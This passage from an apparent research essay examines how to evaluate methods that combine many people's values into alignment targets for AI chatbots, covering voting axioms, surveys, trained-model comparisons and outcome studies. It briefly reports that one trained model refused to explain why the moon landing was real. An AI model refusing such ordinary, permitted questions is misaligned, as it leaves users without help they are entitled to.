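Setting each person's highest utility to 1 and lowest to 0 makes B the better reply in both populations, because it treats the lukewarm minority's slight dislike of A as the strongest possible. Making each person's utilities sum to 1 leaves A ahead in the population with that minority. The two rules also conflict for an evaluator who has only the ballots and wants to limit the worst possible loss. Under the first rule, B can fall short of the best reply by a factor of at most 1.04, and A by up to 1.96, so B is safer. Under the second, B can fall short by up to 4.12 and A by up to 3.88, so A is slightly safer.

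Gölz and colleagues need neither rule, because they require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. But by using the same β for everyone, they still compare how strongly different people care. If everyone is equally reliable, a rater who picks A over B 62% of the time must care less about the choice than one who picks A 99% of the time. But the first rater may care just as much and be distracted while answering. The kidney study, in which people wavered more on close cases, suggests that inconsistency does reflect weak preferences to some extent, but it doesn't show that everyone's answers are equally noisy.

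Doubling a person's utilities has the same effect on the total as counting her twice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this by giving each person a separate weight in the total, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine those weights. An evaluator who normalises people's utilities has therefore decided how much each person counts. She can try several sets of weights to check whether her conclusion depends on that decision. In the homework example, the choice between A and B depends on the weights.

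## Behaviour of the trained model and later outcomes

An evaluator who can't settle how much each person should count could instead train a model on each method's target and compare the results. In the homework example, she would first check whether each model recommends a firm rule or asks about the boy's reasons. She could then find out which model parents prefer, whether the homework gets done, how the boy and his parents get on, and whether they are glad of the advice a year later. Each of these outcomes matters more to the family than the one before, but it can also be affected by more factors other than the aggregation method.

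### A model trained on the public's principles

Huang and colleagues trained two models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own, with the same data, number of training steps and random seed. The models scored as follows.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
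| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, a gap of 22 points means that raters would pick the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just statistically significant. With 500 comparisons for each pair of models, the standard error of that percentage is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

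The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with a benchmark called BBQ. Its questions are about short scenes that don't contain enough information for an answer, and the test is whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. That fits the public constitution, which includes a principle that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's has no specific principle on this.

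The public model did worse than the other model on political opinion, as measured by OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of various groups of Americans. Its answers matched those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. But the public had asked for an impartial chatbot, so declining may be what these people wanted. OpinionQA doesn't measure what people want from a chatbot, since someone can hold strong views on gun control without wanting a chatbot to repeat them.

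The knowledge and mathematics scores show only that the new constitution did not reduce those abilities. The bias result is slight evidence that the model reflects the public's values, because it matches something the public asked for. The most direct evidence comes from an informal test, in which two of the researchers wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. The public model tended to agree with principles found only in its own constitution. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But a model can agree with a principle without following it, and prompts chosen to reveal differences can't show how common those differences are. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. In a better test, raters would see one principle and two unlabelled replies,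 and judge which reply follows the principle more closely. Only about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, so many principles could be tested this way.

Even a perfect score on that test wouldn't show that group-aware consensus was a good way to combine the votes, because the experiment compared a public constitution with a company's. To evaluate the voting rule, the researchers would have to build a second constitution from the same votes with another rule and train a third model. The difference might be small. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, so many rules would produce much the same principles.

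### Who gives the feedback, and how the model learns from it

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied both the people who gave feedback and the technical choices that followed. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. They then trained seven language models on different versions of these data. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

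| Choice | Options compared | Gap in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave feedback | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| How to combine ratings | Keep all, or take the majority | 0.084 |
| How to combine ratings | Keep all, or use only unanimous ones | 0.203 |
| Number of aims | Toxicity alone, or with emotional awareness | 0.084 |
| Training algorithm | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

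In every row, the first option reduced toxicity more. GRPO, the alternative to DPO in the last row, has the model write several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The choice between DPO and GRPO affected toxicity more than the choice between majority vote and keeping every rating, and about four times as much as the choice between women's and men's feedback. On emotional awareness, the gap between the algorithms (0.055) was close to the gaps between liberal and conservative raters (0.049) and between White and Black raters (0.046).

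So the training algorithm can have a much larger effect than the choice of aggregation method, but it doesn't always. Using only unanimous ratings made the largest difference in the table. Much of that difference may come from having less training data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it. Their evidence against majority voting is stronger than their evidence for preserving disagreement. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and majority voting by 0.158. Averaging therefore did almost as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it also leaves a single label per reply. With about three raters per reply and five possible ratings, there will often be no majority, so the result may also depend on how the researchers handled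 those cases.

To separate the effect of the aggregation method from that of the training algorithm, an evaluator should train a model on every target with every algorithm. Three aggregation methods, two algorithms and five random seeds would require 30 models. The same participants should supply the judgements for all of them, and each method should get the same number of training examples. Using five seeds shows how much the models differ by chance. If one method beats another with both algorithms, and by more than the scores vary between seeds, the evaluator can reasonably credit the method. If the methods' ranking changes with the algorithm, she can only recommend a combination of method and algorithm. Huang and colleagues trained one model per constitution with a shared seed, which is a fair comparison but doesn't show how much another seed would have changed the scores.

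She should also check how well each model satisfies its own target, because a weakly trained model could recommend punishment even if its target favours asking about the boy's reasons.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used the public constitution to grade models trained on other people's preferences. The preferences came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings that includes the raters' demographic details. They trained one model on ratings from all the raters and another only on ratings from a panel of 145, drawn by lot to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained a third on everyone's ratings, but weighted each rater by their chance of being selected for such a panel. The panel's model ranked first when graded against the constitution, and the weighted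 model ranked above the unweighted one.

This is a more independent reference than most, because the people who shaped the constitution did not supply the training data. The result supports representative sampling, but it leaves open whether using a panel is better than weighting. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective is the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore give each kind of person the same influence on average, and the winning panel may have done better by chance. They could test this by training on ten panels instead of one.

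### What users choose and what happens to them

Someone who sets up a chatbot for parents may care less about benchmarks than about which model parents would rather use. A good study would give ordinary users two models trained on targets that combine people's values in different ways, hide which is which, and let them ask their own questions for several weeks. Such studies seem to be very rare. Huang and colleagues came closest. Their raters chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn, but judged only helpfulness and harmlessness.

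More often, people compare the targets. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two generated constitutions. For one, a language model inferred principles from people's choices between replies. The other also drew on people's written reasons for their choices and their general statements about how AI should behave. Participants preferred the second constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use. When the researchers trained a model on each, the benchmark scores hardly differed, though the second model put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. People's preference for a document is therefore poor evidence that they would prefer the model trained on it, or even notice a difference.

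Users' choices are also weak evidence about rare problems. Bell and colleagues found that people explaining their choices between actual replies mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness, while people asked about AI in general mentioned fairness and safety far more often. Users have little reason to mention safety when a chatbot already behaves safely. Suppose two models differ on only one prompt in 1,000, where everyone prefers the first model, and users split evenly on the rest. The first model would win 50.05% of comparisons, and an evaluator would need about four million comparisons for that lead to reach two standard errors. Testing the rare prompts separately would work better.

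Users can also like a model for reasons that have little to do with its effect on them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models for about ten minutes, and the researchers compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls. Participants found DeepSeek-V3 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. Yet the models didn't differ significantly in how they changed people's beliefs. Their influence may still have differed, but an evaluator who had only the ratings would have seen a clear difference that didn't appear in the measured changes in belief.

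The people who choose a model may not be the people it affects. For example, parents might love a homework chatbot that makes their sons miserable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods that try to respect disagreement, argues that any claim of success must state whose preferences define success. In this example, the evaluator should also collect outcomes from the sons and report them separately from the parents' outcomes.

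### Judging in hindsight

A parent who has lived with a firm rule for six months knows how it turned out, which none of the 100 voters knew. Her later verdict is a natural reference, but she has seen only one of the two possible outcomes, and the advice may have changed what she values, much as mediated discussion changes people's opinions. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns parents to two chatbots that give different advice, and 80% of each group later say they would take the same advice again. Both kinds of advice may have worked, or each chatbot may have taught parents to approve of what it recommended.

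Parents' regrets can still be evidence for one kind of advice over the other. If 30% of parents who received the firm rule later wish they had explored the boy's reasons, and only 10% of the others wish they had been firmer, the difference is harder to explain by parents' loyalty to the advice they received. However, parents may also find it easier to admit having been too strict than too soft. The evidence would be stronger if the sons agreed with their parents.

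Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply hindsight to whole societies in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on today's judgements will entrench today's moral mistakes. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a version of Llama 3 on texts from that century to stand in for its people. An alignment algorithm learns from these stand-ins one century at a time. After each step, the benchmark summarises the resulting model's answers to moral questions as 19 numbers and compares them with the numbers for each century's stand-in.

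In the test of moral foresight, the score takes each century in turn, finds the model's closest match to that century or any later one, and adds up these matches. With three centuries, a model that matches only the last scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while a model that matches only the first scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress, but they also say that they assume nothing in advance about the direction of moral progress. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the formula measures how well an algorithm anticipates the values that come next, which is progress only if values improved over time. If the centuries were entered in reverse order, the same formula would reward a model for approaching the values of the 13th century.

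To test prediction, Qiu and colleagues compared algorithms that followed current values with algorithms that extended past trends into the future. With DPO, following scored 31.7 out of 45 and the two kinds of extrapolation scored 31.3 and 30.1. With RLHF, the same three approaches scored 23.3, 5.1 and 18.1. The effect of the training method outweighed the differences between the approaches, partly because some runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. This is a useful warning, though the researchers describe the results as exploratory.

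A more basic flaw in the stand-ins is that Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval writing, so its 13th-century version has in effect been trained on accounts of the abolition of slavery. A second language model also cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Newer models avoid contamination from modern text by training only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) suggests using such models for retrospective forecasting, where researchers give the model information about events later than its training text and observe its responses. That could improve tests of moral prediction, though it wouldn't show which predicted changes in values are improvements.

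In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. A majority vote, a Borda count and an average of the 1958 answers would all have returned disapproval. Most Americans today would call that result wrong, but their judgment doesn't help an evaluator choose between the three rules, because it counts equally against each of them.

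Evaluators need reasons beyond the date to say that a past majority was wrong. Without them, a sceptic can rightly object that today's public is only judging the past by its own values. Public values can also get worse, as they did in Germany between 1928 and 1938, and nobody should train a model to anticipate such a change. Many people in the 1958 majority against interracial marriage held false beliefs about race, and the couples who suffered most were too few to affect the result. Hindsight helps an evaluator find such mistakes, but the case against that majority rests on reasons that would have been just as good in 1958.

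People are also unreliable judges of moral change. They tend to believe that the past was more moral than the present. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a randomised study with 240 participants, talking with a model trained on text from before 1930 weakened this belief, compared with talking with a modern model. If a conversation can shift this belief, evaluators shouldn't treat it as a fixed standard.

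### Agreeing on minimum aims

The same difficulty affects every outcome in this section. Ali and colleagues count lower toxicity as better, but the men in their study rated the same replies as less toxic than the women did, so a model that faithfully learned from the men might well score worse. Finished homework is a good outcome only to someone who values it. The evaluator could ask the public which outcomes matter most, but she would need an aggregation method to combine the answers. She would then have to show that this method was good, which is the problem she started with.

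The evaluator can stop the regress by using only aims that both sides accept before they see any results, such as the boy's learning, his safety and his trust in his parents. The objectives in *Chain of Alignment* are aims of this kind. Some people may still reject them, but she can run a test without settling the original dispute.

Shared aims can rule out a method without ranking all the others. Suppose that with the first method's model, 80% of boys finish their homework and 60% say they trust their parents. With the second, the figures are 65% and 80%, and with the third, 60% and 55%. The third method does worse than the other two on both aims, so anyone who accepts the aims should reject it. Choosing between the first two requires weighing homework against trust, which is roughly what the 51 and the 49 disagreed about.

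### Delay and attribution

Even when people agree on the aims, good outcome data are slow and expensive to collect. Suppose one model raises the share of boys who finish their homework from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 9,800 families in each group. If only one parent in five follows the advice, the difference shrinks to 0.4 percentage points, and the evaluator would need 25 times as many families, or about 245,000 per group.

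Random assignment lets an evaluator attribute a difference to the model, even though many other things affect a child's homework. She can attribute it to the aggregation method only if the models also passed the training controls described above. Randomly assigning families would miss effects that spread between them. If millions of parents become stricter because of a chatbot, teachers may come to expect strictness, and parents who never used the chatbot will feel the pressure too. The evaluator could compare whole towns instead, but she would have far fewer towns than families.

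The effects that matter most may take years to appear, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Researchers can measure early signs instead, such as whether a parent and son are still fighting about homework after a month. But a firm rule might end the fights quickly and later make the boy lose interest in school, so at least one study would have to follow families long enough to check whether the early signs predict the later effects.

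## How axiomatic and empirical references differ, and how to combine them

An evaluator can check a method against axioms before anyone trains a model. To check it against an empirical reference, from an endorsement survey to a study that follows families for a year, the evaluator needs results. Axioms are quicker to use, but they test something different, as the homework example shows.

### One set of ballots, two surveys

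The same 100 ballots could come from a population whose majority would be nearly as happy with B, or from one whose minority hardly minds A. Axioms about rankings therefore impose the same requirements on both populations. Majority consistency requires A to come first, and Pareto optimality requires B to rank above C.

Now suppose an evaluator asks the same 100 people which replies they could accept, and each person accepts any reply they value at 0.5 or more.

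| Population | Accept A | Accept B | Accept C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Lukewarm minority | 100% | 49% | 49% |

The survey distinguishes the two populations by scoring B above A in the first and A above B in the second, which matches their average utilities. But B and C get identical scores in both populations, even though all 100 people prefer B to C. A method that returned C for the lukewarm majority would pass the survey with 100% acceptance but fail Pareto optimality.

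The survey's results also depend on how demanding the question is. If people accept only replies they value at 0.95 or more, 51% accept A and 49% accept B in both populations, so the evaluator learns no more about A and B than she knew from the ballots.

### What each verdict rests on

| | Axioms | Surveys and other empirical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every possible profile | These people and these prompts |
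| What a failure shows | The method can go wrong on some profile | Something went wrong here |
| What could overturn the verdict | An error in the proof, or evidence that its assumptions don't hold | A new sample, different wording, or a later survey |
| What it takes for granted | The ballots record what matters, and the property is desirable | People's answers are sincere, and the measure fits the claim |

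Empirical tests can miss rare failures. A method that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a random sample. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom covers the rare cases too, but violating an axiom may matter less than it seems to if the profiles that cause the violation never occur. Nasipuri and colleagues combined the two approaches by using an axiom to define an error, reversing a unanimous preference, and counting how often reward models made that error on real votes.

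Survey data can't refute the proof that an unrestricted reward model ranks replies by Borda score, but a developer's records may show that the theorem doesn't describe her model because raters compared some pairs far more often than others. Abramowitz and Mattei also classify axioms by the parts of a decision they concern. An evaluator needs only the ballots and the result to check whether the result is Pareto-optimal, but she needs to know the rule that produced it to check whether that rule is strategyproof. If a developer publishes only the votes and the finished constitution, evaluators can check for Pareto-optimality but not strategyproofness.

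### A proof and a survey for the same method

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) contains the best example I know of a method with both axiomatic and empirical support. The method is meant to summarise many people's written opinions in a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents those people proportionally. The paper proves that the method would do this if a language model performed two tasks perfectly, then measures how well a real model performs them.

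The axiom they use is *balanced justified representation*. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement must represent n/k people, up to rounding, so five statements for 100 people represent 20 each. Write uᵢ(s) for person i's rating of statement s, and ω(i) for the statement assigned to her. The slate satisfies the axiom if some balanced assignment leaves no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which

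|S| ≥ n/k, uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

In other words, if all members of a group large enough to deserve its own statement rate their assigned statements below some level, then there is no statement α that they all rate at or above that level. Here α can be any text that someone could write, even if nobody has proposed it.

For 100 people and a slate of five statements, the procedure looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. It adds that statement to the slate, removes the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

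To prove this, suppose 20 people could make such a complaint about a statement α at level θ. At the start of the round in which the procedure first removed one of them, all 20 were still present, so α had at least 20 ratings of θ or higher. The procedure chose the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so everyone it removed in that round rated the chosen statement at θ or higher. One of those people was among the 20, so the complaint was false.

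A language model has to write the statements and predict how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. To test its predictions, they asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and their ratings of five example statements, then had the model predict each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was not good at finding groups of people who could agree on a statement, so they used clustering software for that and had the model write a statement for each group.

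Another 100 Americans then rated the finished slate, along with five statements that GPT-4o had written from the same opinions in response to a single prompt.

| Result among 100 new raters | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
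| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Using new raters was a good choice, but the researchers assigned them to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the balanced assignment with the highest average rating. So the 84 people were each judging the statement that suited them best, or close to it, and nobody judged the slate as a whole. The single prompt also did well, and a difference of six people in 100 could be due to chance.

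The groups of five and nine are reassuring, because it would have taken a group of 20 to show that this assignment violated the axiom. However, the researchers tested only the five statements on the other slate, whereas the axiom covers every possible statement, so they acknowledge that they can't settle whether either slate satisfies it. For high-stakes uses, they propose having participants also vote on one another's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

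A developer may also have to decide how to use a slate. Suppose the procedure could pick two of the three homework replies, each to represent 50 people. If the majority is lukewarm, it would return A and B, and the developer would still have to choose between them or train the chatbot to offer both. If the minority is lukewarm, it would return A twice. Only 50 of A's 51 supporters fit into the first group, so the second group contains the remaining supporter, who would get almost nothing from B, and the other 49 people, who like A nearly as much as B. The procedure distinguishes these cases by using ratings, so it also depends on people using the rating scale in the same way.

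### Putting measured errors into the guarantee

The original proof assumes that the language model makes no errors. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, prove what happens when it does. Their procedure limits the slate's total length instead of the number of statements. They describe the model's errors with four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
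- δ is the number of rating points by which the statements it writes can fall short.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that its statements attract.
- μ is the share of the permitted length that it effectively uses when searching for a statement.

With these errors, a group can still have a complaint. But the procedure guarantees that no group at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size has a complaint in which every member rates their assigned statement more than 2β + δ points below θ. For example, let β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1. If a group would normally need 20 people to deserve the statement it wants, the guarantee covers only groups of 25 or more, and only against shortfalls of more than two points.

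An evaluator could in principle measure the model's errors and calculate the guarantee from them, but β is the largest error for any person and statement, and the 0.93 points that Fish and colleagues measured is an average. If even one prediction could be wrong by three points on a scale from 0 to 6, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of six points, which is the full range of the scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure could improve on 2β + δ in the worst case, though the results were much better than that in their simulations with random errors.

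They also built a working version, PROSE, and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They could not ask the writers to rate the slates, so they had GPT-4o estimate the ratings. They wrote a separate prompt for this, which made the model reason before giving a score, because using PROSE's own predictions would "unfairly favor PROSE". On a scale from 1 to 6, PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87, and the four simpler methods between 2.54 and 3.28. PROSE came first on all four sets, and 14 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level.

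The sequel's evidence about people is weaker than the original's, although its theorem is stronger. Boehmer and colleagues cite the relatively low correlation between the two sets of predictions as evidence that the evaluation was independent. But both sets were supposed to predict the same people's ratings, so a low correlation also suggests that at least one of them was inaccurate. The test for axiom violations also gave PROSE an advantage, because it used statements that PROSE had generated and already considered when choosing its slate.

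### Do people accept the axioms?

An axiom is more convincing as a reference if the people affected would accept it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people accept six axioms about choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, under which a person who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Participants could let such a rule make some of their choices, with real money at stake. They accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and deliberately unreasonable opposites about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to any rule.

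The participants then made their own choices and often broke the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and kept both in just over a third. An evaluator therefore can't infer from people's choices which axioms they accept, or the other way round. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have examined whether people break axioms by mistake or on purpose.

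One of the six axioms requires that someone who picks an option from a list of three still picks it when one of the others is withdrawn. Borda's rule violates the group version of this axiom on the homework ballots. But people who want their own choices to be consistent may not demand the same of a group. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that their method could also test rules for collective decisions. An evaluator could show the 100 people that B won only because C was on the list, then ask whether they want to change the rule or keep the result.

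In a second line of research, people do the aggregating themselves. In *The Will of the People*, participants chose for a group they didn't belong to, knowing only how its members ranked the options. They assigned tasks to workers or chose which political party would get a donation. *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) reports that most people cared more about sparing others their last choice than about giving them their first. An earlier version of *The Will of the People*, titled *Interpreting the Will of the People*, reports that few participants followed majority rule. *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues, 2023) reports that German legislators also give more weight to avoiding last choices.

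Most of these participants would probably pick B in the homework example, since nobody ranks it last, which gives some support for using Borda's rule over majority rule. But Ambuehl and Bernheim found that people use ranks to guess how strongly others feel. That guess would be wrong when the minority is lukewarm, because the 49 people who rank A last still value it at 0.9. Ambuehl and Bernheim also found that rules that are hard to manipulate tend to produce results people dislike, so people who accept strategyproofness when someone explains it may object to the outcomes it requires.

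People may also accept a procedure because it sounds good in general. In one survey, 1,000 Americans considered who or what should determine the instructions for a powerful AI system. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Letting users decide was fairly popular for a personal assistant but less so for an AI that advises a government. The most popular option overall was to have the AI consider many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society. This result is encouraging for proposals to align AI with a process of reflection, but the option's one-sentence description didn't define "best", and the respondents hadn't seen any decisions the process might produce.

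### Measuring something that has no accepted criterion

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A researcher who writes a questionnaire about anxiety can't check it against people's true level of anxiety, because no accepted measure exists. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such a researcher state a theory of what anxiety is and how it relates to things she can observe, then test the theory's predictions. For example, scores should rise before an exam and be higher among people who seek treatment for anxiety. No single result is conclusive, but researchers have more reason to trust the questionnaire as it passes more tests that it could have failed.

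In their account, a prediction may fail because the questionnaire doesn't measure anxiety, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. The researcher has to run further tests to find out which.

An evaluator can treat "how well a result represents people" in the same way. If a survey measures this, its scores should fall when the result is built without the ballots of the 49. People whose opinions the method left out should object more than others, as they did in the test of the AI mediator's predecessor. Lengthening the text without changing its content should hardly affect the scores.

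In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a good measure should agree with different methods of measuring the same thing and should not agree too closely with measures of something else. The moral graph survey needed the second check. If people's answers about representation closely followed how much they enjoyed talking to the chatbot, the 89.1% would be weak evidence about representation.

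Construct validation can show that a survey measures representation or acceptance, but not that a developer should care more about either than about the boy's welfare.

### An evaluation plan

Before choosing references, an evaluator needs to know which claims each one can support.

| Reference | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out votes | The target predicts how similar people vote | Whether those votes should decide |
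| Participants' endorsement | The people consulted accept the result | Whether anyone else does |
| Fresh raters | A wider public accepts the result | Whether it is good for the people affected |
| Judgements after deliberation | People who have studied the question hold this view | Whether the briefing influenced them unfairly |
| Experts | The advice is sound by the standards of their field | How to weigh competing aims |
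| Axioms | The method never makes a specified kind of error with ballots | Whether the ballots record what matters |
| Simulated populations | The method works if people are like the simulated ones | Whether they are |
| Behaviour of trained models | The targets lead to different behaviour | Whether the difference is an improvement |
| Later outcomes | The advice served a particular aim | How much that aim should count |
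| Language models as judges | The result scores well on a measure that people have checked | Whether the scores hold for new kinds of result |

Suppose the evaluator wants to compare two methods of producing a target for a chatbot that advises parents. She could proceed in six steps.

1. She states a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "American parents of school-age children find replies based on method X more acceptable than replies based on method Y". She also names the kinds of prompt it covers.

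2. She screens both methods with axioms that participants accept before they know which reply each axiom favours. Clone robustness is a good candidate, even though here it counts against the rule that picks B. She then counts the violations on ballots that neither method has used.

3. She fixes the measure before seeing any results. This includes the wording of the question, the rating that counts as acceptance, the groups she will report separately, and the result that would count against her claim. Otherwise she could choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 after learning which one favours her method.

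4. She recruits raters who took no part in the consultation and doesn't tell them which method produced which reply. She adds replies from a deliberately bad method as a check on the measure. Experts who helped with neither method judge only what their training covers, such as whether a firm rule is likely to work.

5. She asks some of the raters again two weeks later and has several experts judge the same replies. She can then report each method's score next to its noise ceiling.

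6. She looks for agreement between references whose errors have different causes.

To see why the last step matters, suppose two references each identify the better method 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those agreements are correct (0.64 / 0.68). If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time. Nobody knows how accurate a reference for values really is, but a second language model from the same family adds little to the first because it tends to make the same errors. A small panel of parents would probably add more, even if each parent were a less consistent judge.

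### When references conflict

The evaluator should first check whether the references test the same claim. With a lukewarm majority, A satisfies majority consistency but only 51% of people accept it, while everyone accepts B. Both findings are correct. She should rely on the axiom if her claim was that the chatbot follows the majority's first choice. If she claimed that parents would accept the advice, she should rely on the survey and report that the method returning A did worse. Similarly, Low and colleagues found that no method was both the most representative and the most useful to a policymaker, so an evaluator would have to say beforehand which she needs.

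If two references test the same claim and disagree, one of them may be wrong. Suppose participants endorse a result but raters who didn't take part reject it. The participants may understand the reasons for the result better, or they may be justifying the effort they put in. The evaluator can give new raters the same explanation the participants received, without the hour of work. If the new raters approve, the participants probably endorsed the result because they were better informed, although the explanation may also have been persuasive but misleading. The evaluator should also repeat both surveys if the difference is small enough that noise could explain it.

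A conflict is easier to resolve when people find C acceptable but all prefer B, because the developer can switch to B without making any of them worse off by their own account. I would follow the unanimous preference unless there is reason to distrust the ballots.

Other conflicts will remain, and an overall average would hide them, because there is no natural way to weigh satisfying an axiom against raising acceptance by ten percentage points. It is more useful to report which method wins on each reference and then show the conflict to the people affected, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their participants. Some of the 100 people might drop the axiom, and others might change their minds about the reply. The lottery experiment suggests that quite a few will want to keep both the axiom and their view of the reply, and the developer will then have to choose and explain the choice.
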